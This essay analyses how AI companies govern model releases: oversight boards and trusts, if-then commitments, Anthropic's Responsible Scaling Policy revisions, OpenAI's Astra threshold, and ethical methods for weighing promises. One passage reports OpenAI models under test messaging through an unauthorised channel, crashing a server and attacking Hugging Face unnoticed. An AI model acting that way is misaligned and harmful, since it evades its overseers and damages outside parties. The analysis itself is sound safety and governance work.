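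The founders can also help to abolish the trust. Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, had written before the sale that a supermajority of investors could end it. By November, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that dissolution required all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders. This protects the trustees well against outside investors, who can't remove the trust unless every founder agrees, but less well against the company's leadership. Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Any one founder could block the dissolution, so the trust's survival may depend on at least one of them valuing it more than the launch.

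Expertise is another concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. Both have experience running large organisations, and a drug company's chief executive knows a good deal about products that need approval before sale, but they would still need specialists to tell them whether a test of an AI model was any good.

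### Shared directors, limited time and second-hand information

Many of the people who oversee OpenAI's business for the nonprofit also help to run that business. In November 2025 the SSC had four members, and all except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. If the committee decides by majority, the other three can outvote him. In September 2026 he was still the only nonprofit director who did not serve on both boards, and the deadline for a second was late October. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

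Defenders of shared directors can point out that the mission-only rule applies on both boards, so a director who sits on both has the same duty on safety matters in either role. Such a director also learns about launch plans early enough to influence them. But even without conflicting duties, a director may have conflicting habits and loyalties. Someone who approved a launch plan in March will find it awkward to halt the launch in June. A committee with a majority from outside the corporation's board would avoid this problem, although its members would know less about the business and would need better reports.

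The members' limited time is harder to defend. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the two groups found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help these directors oversee the corporation, though it had hired people to give out grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. The nonprofit could afford oversight staff, since its stake in the business is worth close to $200 billion.

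Part-time members need little staff if the burden of proof falls on management. The committee can then refuse to clear a model without proving that it is dangerous, and management's staff have to do the research to show that the safeguards work. A small committee can have a large effect this way, and requests for more data have delayed some of OpenAI's releases. But someone has to notice which data are missing. An experienced evaluator who reported only to the committee could do that, and employing a few would cost very little compared with delaying a major model by a week.

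The most serious objection is that managers can mislead a committee in a briefing without saying anything false, by leaving out an early warning or placing it deep in a long document. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief its committee on test results for major releases, and that the committee would also meet representatives of the safety teams.

There were several warning signs inside OpenAI before its models breached Hugging Face. The models had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to an ongoing test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber testing three days later. The models then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that they were responsible. Not For Private Gain could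 not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier incidents.

OpenAI's staff probably did not recognise what the messages in May meant, so executives could not have briefed the committee about it. But by early July the company knew that models under test had brought down a server. A rule sending such incidents straight to the committee, without anyone first judging their importance, would have given members a chance to ask questions before testing resumed. They might still have missed the significance, since the specialists did.

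Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of a report and approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the risk that a second check will repeat management's errors, since reviewers the trustees have approved are less likely to do so. But the trustees must first suspect that a report needs review, and Anthropic still proposes the reviewers. OpenAI has not disclosed a similar power for its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), though the committee could presumably demand an outside test as a condition of release.

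### OpenAI's board in November 2023

All of these designs assume that the company will obey. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used the greatest power directors have and dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, so investors had no formal way to stop them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that the staff held valuable shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft and several venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return. He returned after five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

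Fried concludes that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that they thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company, yet he stayed, while the board members and several leading researchers most concerned about safety left. Fried and Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them the next year, gave the partner permanent rights and later spun off its ice cream business.

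Altman's dismissal is good evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board whose legal authority nobody disputes. It is weaker evidence that they would defeat a committee that delays a release. Safety was reportedly only part of the reason for dismissing him, and removing a popular leader threatens employees far more than moving a launch date. A delay is also temporary, and management can end it by improving the safeguards. A board whose only strong measure is to dismiss the chief executive may wait for a crisis before acting, whereas a committee can routinely use a power to delay releases. The two cases are more alike if the committee blocks the company's main product for many months, because staff would then fear for the value of their shares.

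Fried doesn't conclude that such bodies should be stronger. He argues that OpenAI's current directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, and prefers Anthropic's arrangement because the trustees know that others can remove them. He expects them to push the company in a certain direction and back off if investors strongly object. Backing off may help the trust survive, and modest influence over many decisions could prevent more harm than a strong power that the company abolishes after its first use. But trustees who back off whenever the cost is high will be of little use for the most important releases.

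When customers and investors asked in 2023 whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel told them it could not. This reassured investors more than it did people who hoped the trust could overrule the company's leaders. Those leaders also have more to lose now. NPR valued each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion after the share sale.

A committee that stops an important launch will have to explain the decision to employees who have spent months on the model and own shares in the company. They are more likely to accept the decision if the company published the grounds for it before the model existed, because nobody can then accuse the committee of inventing a reason to stop that particular model.

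## The case for limits fixed in advance

When a company publishes its grounds for stopping a release before it has built the model, it settles much of the argument early. Once the model is ready, the review body only has to check whether any of those grounds apply. Supporters of limits fixed in advance think this matters more than who sits on the review body. Executives, directors and outsiders all find it harder to be strict when a model is finished and customers want it. Being strict is easier a year earlier, when nobody knows which model the limit will stop or how much money will depend on it.

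People who disagree about the danger can also agree on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, makes this argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Someone who expects AI to help terrorists make weapons soon and someone who doubts it ever will can both sign a promise that applies only if it does. The first expects the promise to require strong safeguards before long, while the second expects to pay for little more than tests. The promise also helps with planning, because teams know which safeguards they will need and can hire people early enough to build them.

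Limits fixed in advance also help reviewers, because a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous can point to a score above the limit instead of having to defend a personal opinion against everyone who wants the launch.

Without a written limit, people may get used to risks that grow gradually. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause development if a model showed apparent deception. Models have since behaved this way, and the essay proposes that companies act as if they had made the promise. The example illustrates well how people get used to growing risks, although someone writing in 2020 could easily have been wrong about which behaviour signals danger.

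### How an if-then commitment works

In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company will delay release or development until certain safeguards are in place. In Karnofsky's main example, the ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that can't do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

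Finding out whether the "if" has come true is difficult. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give people without expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had everything except the model. Researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick tests. Most tests that companies ran in 2024 were simpler still, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

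A simple test can show that a model is safe, because a model that fails easy questions is unlikely to guide anyone through the much harder task. Passing the test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it might still be of little use in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a buffer by bringing in the safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near. This makes the promise safer, but the company may pay for safeguards it doesn't need yet.

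METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was an early promoter of limits fixed in advance and was advising companies on such policies in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called these policies a first step and predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks.

### Why a sincere promise may not hold

A commitment device is an arrangement that people make now to stop themselves from doing something they expect to find tempting later. A promise alone lasts only while the person wants to keep it, so a commitment device makes breaking it impossible or expensive. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be untied. A smoker who wants to quit can give a friend $1,000 to keep if the smoker starts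 again.

In the earlier example, a delay avoids $60 million of expected harm, of which the company would bear $6 million. Suppose the company writes its promise a year before launch, when it expects a delay to cost $5 million. Delaying would leave it $1 million better off, so it promises sincerely. By launch, a rival is close behind and the delay would cost $40 million. Keeping the promise would now leave the company $34 million worse off, so it wants to break it, although the delay would still leave society $20 million better off. The company would keep its promise only if the penalty for breaking it were more than $34 million.

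The company may not want such a penalty. Suppose it knew from the start that a delay had a one in eight chance of costing $40 million and would otherwise cost nothing. The expected cost is still $5 million, and the company can choose between two kinds of promise:

- Binding promise (always delay): $6 million − $5 million = $1 million gain
- Breakable promise (delay only when it is free): 7/8 × $6 million = $5.25 million gain

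The breakable promise is worth $4.25 million more to the company than the binding one, but the binding one is worth more to society, at $55 million compared with $52.5 million. The company will therefore bind itself only if it gains at least $4.25 million from being believed, perhaps because the promise attracts good staff or persuades rivals to make the same one. It would gain most if people thought the promise was binding but the company could still break it. This can happen without anyone lying if the staff who describe the promise as binding believe that it is.

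### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic defined both levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. The company would pause if a model was going to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

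Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy had an escape clause from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

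With version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic also admitted the small lapses mentioned earlier. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. This lapse is more revealing than the late tests because Anthropic had written a limit that it did not know how to measure.

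The policy faced its first major test in May 2025. Anthropic was unsure whether its newest models had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. To meet the standard, it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. This is good evidence that a limit fixed in advance can change what a company does. In the same month, however, Anthropic amended the security half of the standard so that safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company called this a minor revision, and it may have been a sensible correction, but it came at a convenient time for Anthropic.

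The next threshold that Anthropic's models approached concerned AI research. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached this threshold. It admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had done so, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised with the previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement for a written explanation.

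Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also dropped the commitment to pause, and the company gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the higher levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable states was not currently possible.

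Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead it kept the ASL-3 protections as its own commitment and turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. For its future work, it now publishes a roadmap of goals and grades its progress, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which a company can do without becoming any more secure. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched them, and set more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

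Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting position has also changed. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, the policy therefore now favours weaker safeguards instead of strong ones.

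The next three versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified the new threshold for AI research and confirmed that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the powers over outside review described earlier. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

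### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of its release, 24 February 2026. He argues that a rigid promise is useful only if its author can predict the future well enough to choose the right one. A wrong promise, he says, diverts safety staff from more important work, and people start to follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

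Karnofsky's examples come from inside the company. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, was difficult but achievable. It needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made clear to all of them that the leadership wanted it done. The policy's effect on security was more mixed. Staff concentrated on a few prominent measures to protect model weights, possibly at the expense of many small improvements that would have made the whole company safer. ASL-4 was worse, because most people took it to require defences against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build these in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as much.

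He also describes a problem with fixed limits. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. He therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but his account suggests that a fixed limit can move commercial pressure from the release decision to the test of whether the limit has been reached. In the invented example, under a rule to delay if a model has a certain ability, the company stands to lose $34 million if it finds that ability. The people who design and interpret the test usually work for the company.

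Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should commit to pausing alone. He expects some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and most people would see it as a false alarm because the evidence is so ambiguous. He says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of these policies. He hopes the public goals will still motivate staff, because missing them would be embarrassing and affect performance reviews, but he calls this an open question.

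In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, and had presented it as an explicit commitment that others could hold the company to. The critic argued that the published conditions for a pause had never been the ones that mattered, because the leadership could change them whenever it no longer thought a pause was wise. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. A third pointed out that Karnofsky would benefit through his wife when Anthropic sold shares.

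Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that his writing on if-then commitments had generally discussed escape clauses. His 2024 paper does discuss one. It also defines if-then commitments as including a promise to delay if necessary, and the definition doesn't mention rivals.

The critics are largely right about the past, since Anthropic benefited from a promise that many people thought was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. He has a better case about the future, because a promise that a company would abandon as soon as it became expensive gives people false confidence. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an open change to a pause commitment that the company would have escaped by arguing that it contributed little to the risk.

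They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Competition explains why a company would drop a promise to pause for years, but not why it would omit less demanding promises like these.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold and Astra

OpenAI's rule for its highest threshold looked firmer. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, if a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The first version, from December 2023, allowed further development only if the model's remaining risk, with safeguards in place, scored "high" or lower. Under version 2, OpenAI could end the halt by specifying adequate safeguards and controls,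 though it also had to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

In cybersecurity, the "if" was fairly clear. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when someone gives it only a general goal. The "then" was still blank when Astra approached the threshold in August 2026, because OpenAI had not finished its planned update. Events then moved quickly:

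- **7 August:** OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but not work that already met them.
- **18 August:** OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many other tasks, but smaller training runs and tests continued.
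- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large training run under new safety and security requirements.
- **1 September:** OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI paused part of its development and restarted its largest run four days before it formally announced that Astra was Critical. It may still have followed the wording of its rule, because by then it had described the safeguards that a Critical model needs. However, a rule with a buffer would have required a full halt on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. The threshold was also only part of the reason for the partial pause, which the Hugging Face incident had helped prompt.

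The threshold did have some effect, and OpenAI's response shows that it considered more than sales. On 7 August, the company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and it wrote that its higher security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. It also initially limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

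OpenAI also reached a clear answer about Astra's abilities in less than four weeks. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. By contrast, Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after bringing in ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Testers can safely attack real software on an isolated computer, but they can't ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon. Thresholds fixed in advance are therefore likely to work better for cyberattacks than for biology.

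The safeguards were harder to judge. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework had no pass mark for a Critical model, so nobody outside the company could check whether 91.5% was enough. OpenAI had to decide what was enough when the model was nearly ready for release, which advance limits should prevent. Not For Private Gain criticised the company for improvising these measures and noted that the halt rule does not appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which carries legal penalties.

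Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports disagreement among security specialists about the August pause. Matt Sayar, director of AI at the security firm ArmorCode, welcomed it. John Strand, who owns a security company, was less impressed because OpenAI had spent more than a year warning others about the need for safeguards without adopting them itself. Nick Mo, chief executive of Ridge Security Technology, objected that freely downloadable models already had similar abilities, so restricting OpenAI's customers would do little to stop criminals.

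### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI's rival-release clause covers the situation Mo describes. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

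A company that sets the conditions for such a clause in advance is less likely to invent an excuse later. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. That requirement offers much less protection if the rival has almost no safeguards, since nearly anything would be more protective.

The condition about overall risk depends heavily on what counts as a meaningful increase. Suppose a rival's model creates a 10% chance of a $20 billion disaster, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would raise the chance to 10.5%. That adds $100 million of expected harm, as much as releasing at once did in the earlier example, even though the increase is small relative to the existing risk. If four companies each add half a percentage point, they add $400 million of expected harm, although each can say that it made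 little difference. OpenAI itself decides whether an increase is meaningful, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Under METR's original proposal, a company that used its escape clause would have had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its development was no longer safe, whereas OpenAI only has to acknowledge that it is changing its safeguards. Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording was too strong, because METR assumed that tests would show the danger more clearly than they have. Even so, a company could be required to publish its estimate of the added risk, which would let outsiders dispute its use of the word "meaningfully". OpenAI did not cite its own escape clause when it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient.

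### Whether a rule can bind a company that can rewrite it

Within OpenAI's management, the chief executive has the final say on both releases and changes to the framework, and can therefore change an inconvenient limit.

Such a limit can still influence decisions. In the invented example, suppose that rewriting the promise would cost the company $10 million through public criticism and lost recruits. The company's share of the avoided harm is $6 million, so it would keep the promise as long as a delay cost less than $16 million. Without the promise, it would accept only delays that cost less than $6 million. The promise therefore changes the decision when a delay costs between $6 million and $16 million, but not when it costs $40 million.

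Anthropic's history fits this pattern. It met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, then rewrote the policy before it reached the much more expensive levels. But the thresholds were ambiguous, so cost may not have been the only reason. Companies can also slow down without a rule. In November 2026, nine months after it dropped the commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model.

The promise would hold in more cases if it cost more to amend. If rewriting the promise cost the company $54 million, the company would accept every delay that benefits society, meaning those costing it up to $60 million. If rewriting cost more than that, the company would also accept some delays that do more harm than good. Karnofsky is therefore right that companies need to be able to change bad rules. Nobody can set the cost of rewriting this precisely, but it should be well above what a few days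 of criticism would cost the company.

One way to do this is with a notice period. A company could promise that stricter limits apply immediately, while looser ones apply only six months after it announces them. If the missing safeguards would take two months to build, the company could release the model sooner by keeping the rule than by changing it. A six-month notice period would have delayed Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025. It would probably not have stopped version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted before it reached the higher levels. To restrain early changes as well, a company would need to require consent from someone outside management, such as a board committee or a trust.

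These procedures have drawbacks. A company that can't easily relax its limits may write weaker or vaguer ones. Karnofsky says he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected changes to be so difficult. Someone also has to decide whether a change makes the limits looser. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause but introduced regular reports on risk, including risks from some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The company could have described this version as stricter or looser, depending on which change it emphasised.

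## The case for judging each conflict on its merits, with written reasons

Even people who write a limit carefully can fail to foresee some situations. A company might promise both to keep harmful answers rare and not to turn away people who need help, then find that the filter it needs to keep the first promise makes it break the second. People who favour case-by-case judgement want a review body to study each conflict, decide which consideration matters more, and write down why.

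Supporters of case-by-case judgement argue that rules never remove the need for judgement. In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan defends the view that nobody can list every exception to a moral rule. If that is right, a company can keep adding clauses and still reach a case that none of them covers. Someone will then use judgement, perhaps by quietly deciding what a word in the rule means or whether a test counts. It is better to do this openly, so that other people can check the reasoning.

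General principles give even less help in a conflict. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) points out that people agree on phrases such as "the benefit of humanity" because agreeing commits them to very little. A more specific principle can be too strict. A House of Lords committee proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some algorithms diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but can't provide a full explanation, so following the principle could lead to avoidable deaths.

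Whittlestone and colleagues use "tension" for any conflict between important values or goals where achieving one appears to require giving up the other. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of the other. Others are contingent: they come from the limits of current technology or institutions, and further research might remove them. A committee should find out which kind it faces before weighing the values, because waiting for a better filter, for example, can resolve only a contingent tension.

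If a company has no agreed method for making the trade-off, its staff will still make it. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) warns that developers may settle conflicts haphazardly by letting one principle dominate. Moral philosophy and constitutional law offer four methods that are more orderly, and they are easiest to compare on a single case.

### A promise, a rival and a three-week fix

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions, including medical ones. It promised no general release until harmful answers fall to 1 in 10,000 relevant conversations, meaning those in which someone asks for medical advice. The rate is now 1 in 2,000. Engineers can fix the problem in three weeks, but a rival will launch a similar product in ten days. The company expects 200,000 relevant conversations a week after full release, so the number of harmful answers each week would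 be:

- Full release at the promised rate: 200,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20
- Full release now: 200,000 ÷ 2,000 = 100
- Release to 5% of users now: 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5

The small release would cause fewer harmful answers than the promise allows, but each medical conversation would carry five times the promised risk. Over the three weeks, full release would produce about 300 harmful answers and the small release about 15. Waiting would produce none, but the company would launch eleven days after its rival.

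### Weighing duties against each other

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued that people have several basic duties and that none of them always takes priority. His list includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not injuring them. He called these prima facie duties, which hold unless they conflict with a weightier duty. When two conflict, a person has to study the situation and form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which is weightier.

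A promise still matters when something outweighs it. Ross would miss a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident, but he would still owe the friend something for missing it. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, Ross thought it right to keep the promise. Only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. He also considered the duty not to injure people stricter than the duty to help them.

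In the chatbot case, full release would break a promise and injure people, but it would give users the product three weeks sooner. The rival's launch puts more pressure on the company, but it also reduces what users lose if the company waits, because they can use the rival's product after ten days. A delay could still increase the total harm if the rival's product is more dangerous. If the rival's rate were 1 in 1,000, for example, users who chose its product would face twice the risk. The company would need evidence of the rival's rate to use this argument, and without that evidence Ross's method rules out full release.

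The small release is a closer decision. It would help many people but give harmful answers to about five of them a week. If the company chose it, the company would owe users at least a warning, and help for anyone it harmed.

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress adapted this way of thinking for medicine, using four groups of principles: respect for people's own decisions, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts their example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go later, and whether another physician could take over.

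*Challenging Operations*, a paper on ethics for aid workers, summarises their six conditions for breaking one duty to fulfil another. There must be good reasons for preferring the other duty, a realistic chance of achieving its aim, and no morally better alternative. The breach must be as small as the aim allows. The person must also limit any damage and treat everyone affected impartially. Full release of the chatbot fails the third condition because the company has at least two better alternatives.

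Even with these conditions, two careful people can weigh the same duties and disagree, with no way to show who is right. The philosopher Henry Richardson, whom Furlan quotes, objected that intuitive balancing is arbitrary and lacks "rational grounding".

### Making the promise more exact

Richardson proposed a different approach, specification, in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). When two norms conflict, a committee adds detail to one of them until they no longer do, instead of weighing them against each other.

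In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp gives the example of a physician who also does research. She owes her present patients the best care and future patients new knowledge. A hospital could forbid physicians to do research on their own patients. If that would prevent valuable work, it could instead allow both roles and require physicians to tell patients about the conflict of interest.

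*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) sets out a strict test for specification. Every action that satisfies the more exact rule must also satisfy the original one. Following a patient's written instructions fails this test as a more exact version of respecting the patient's choices. The patient may have changed their mind without updating the document, so someone could follow the instructions without respecting the choice.

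The company might try to clarify its promise by restating it as "no more than 20 harmful answers a week". This fails the test because it changes the promise. If the product were unpopular and had only 40,000 relevant conversations a week, a full release at today's rate of harmful answers would satisfy the new wording but break the original promise.

A second attempt is better: "until the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, release only to informed volunteers, up to 5% of users". "General release" plausibly means opening the product to the public, and a small group who have agreed to a known risk is not the public. The company would find it much harder to argue that it had kept its word if it picked 5% of its users at random and told them nothing.

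The new rule is easy to reuse, but someone reading it a year later would not know that a rival's launch had prompted it. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* objects that specified rules hide the conflicts that produced them. A committee can largely solve this by keeping its reasons with the rule. The timing is a harder problem, because a company is most likely to look for a more exact meaning when the plain one blocks something it wants to do.

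### Reasoning from settled cases

Casuistry starts from cases that people have already settled and compares the new one with them. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin's 1988 book, *The Abuse of Casuistry*, defends this method and describes commissioners who largely agreed on practical recommendations but disagreed as soon as they discussed principles. A committee that includes an engineer, a lawyer and a doctor may have the same experience.

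In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen compares a new case with a series of similar ones, including a paradigm case whose answer is clear, and uses the similarities and differences to guide the decision. Suppose the company's committee has settled two cases. In one, it held back a model with a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 1,000, although the launch date was already public. In the other, it let 500 nurses try a model with a rate of 1 in 1,500 after telling them about its faults.

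Full release of the chatbot is close to the first case. Release to informed volunteers looks more like the trial with the nurses, and the chatbot is slightly safer than the model used in that trial. However, nurses can often recognise bad medical advice, and most volunteers can't. If the committee thinks the trial was acceptable because the nurses agreed to it, the release to volunteers can go ahead, but if it was acceptable because the nurses could protect themselves, the trial gives the company little support.

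The facts of the two cases can't settle which reason matters. Beauchamp objects to casuistry in general on this ground, arguing that people need some principle to decide which similarities are important. The starting point matters too. *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* lists the common objection that different paradigm cases lead to different conclusions. A committee that had never run the trial with nurses would probably tell the company to wait.

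### The proportionality test

Courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a constitutional right. Alexy (2003), in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, explains it through decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Adapted to a safety promise, the test asks:

1. Would breaking the promise help to achieve the aim at all?
2. Could the company achieve the aim about as well with a smaller breach?
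3. Is the aim important enough to justify the damage that remains?

For the third question, Alexy proposes a Law of Balancing: the greater the damage to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades both the damage and the importance as light, moderate or serious. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes only lightly with their business, and the health reasons are serious, so the German court found the requirement clearly justified.

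A harder case concerned *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks, which the constitutional court considered a serious interference with free expression. It rated the insult "born Murderer" as moderate at most, and so not enough to justify damages, because the magazine had jokingly described many people as "born" something. It found that "cripple" was a serious attack on the officer's dignity and could justify damages.

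*Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that Alexy's theory represents how German courts apply the proportionality test, but a review body can use his steps either way.

In the chatbot case, the committee finds an option at the second step that the company might have missed. Suppose the company can add a crude filter that refuses 80% of medical questions. At the present rate, the other 40,000 conversations a week would produce 20 harmful answers, or 1 for every 10,000 of the full 200,000 medical conversations. The company could then release the chatbot to everyone and meet its standard. But it would turn away 160,000 requests for medical advice a week, some of them urgent. Alexy says that when an alternative damages a third interest like this, the second step can't settle the matter and the committee has to balance the interests.

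At the third step, full release without the filter is a serious breach, because everyone who asks for medical advice would face five times the promised risk. If the company waits, users go ten days without such a product and eleven more with only the rival's. That is a light loss for most of them, so full release is disproportionate. For the small release to volunteers, a committee could reasonably grade both the breach and the loss from waiting as light. Alexy's rule then permits the release, because it forbids a breach only when the breach is more serious than the loss from avoiding it.

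### Did the promise concern the rate or the harm?

In the ordinary version of the case, all four methods rule out full release and permit waiting. They differ on the small release. Under Ross's method, it would have to do much more good than keeping the promise, so the method probably favours waiting. Specification allows the small release for informed volunteers. Under casuistry, the answer depends on why the trial with the nurses was acceptable. The proportionality test narrowly permits the release.

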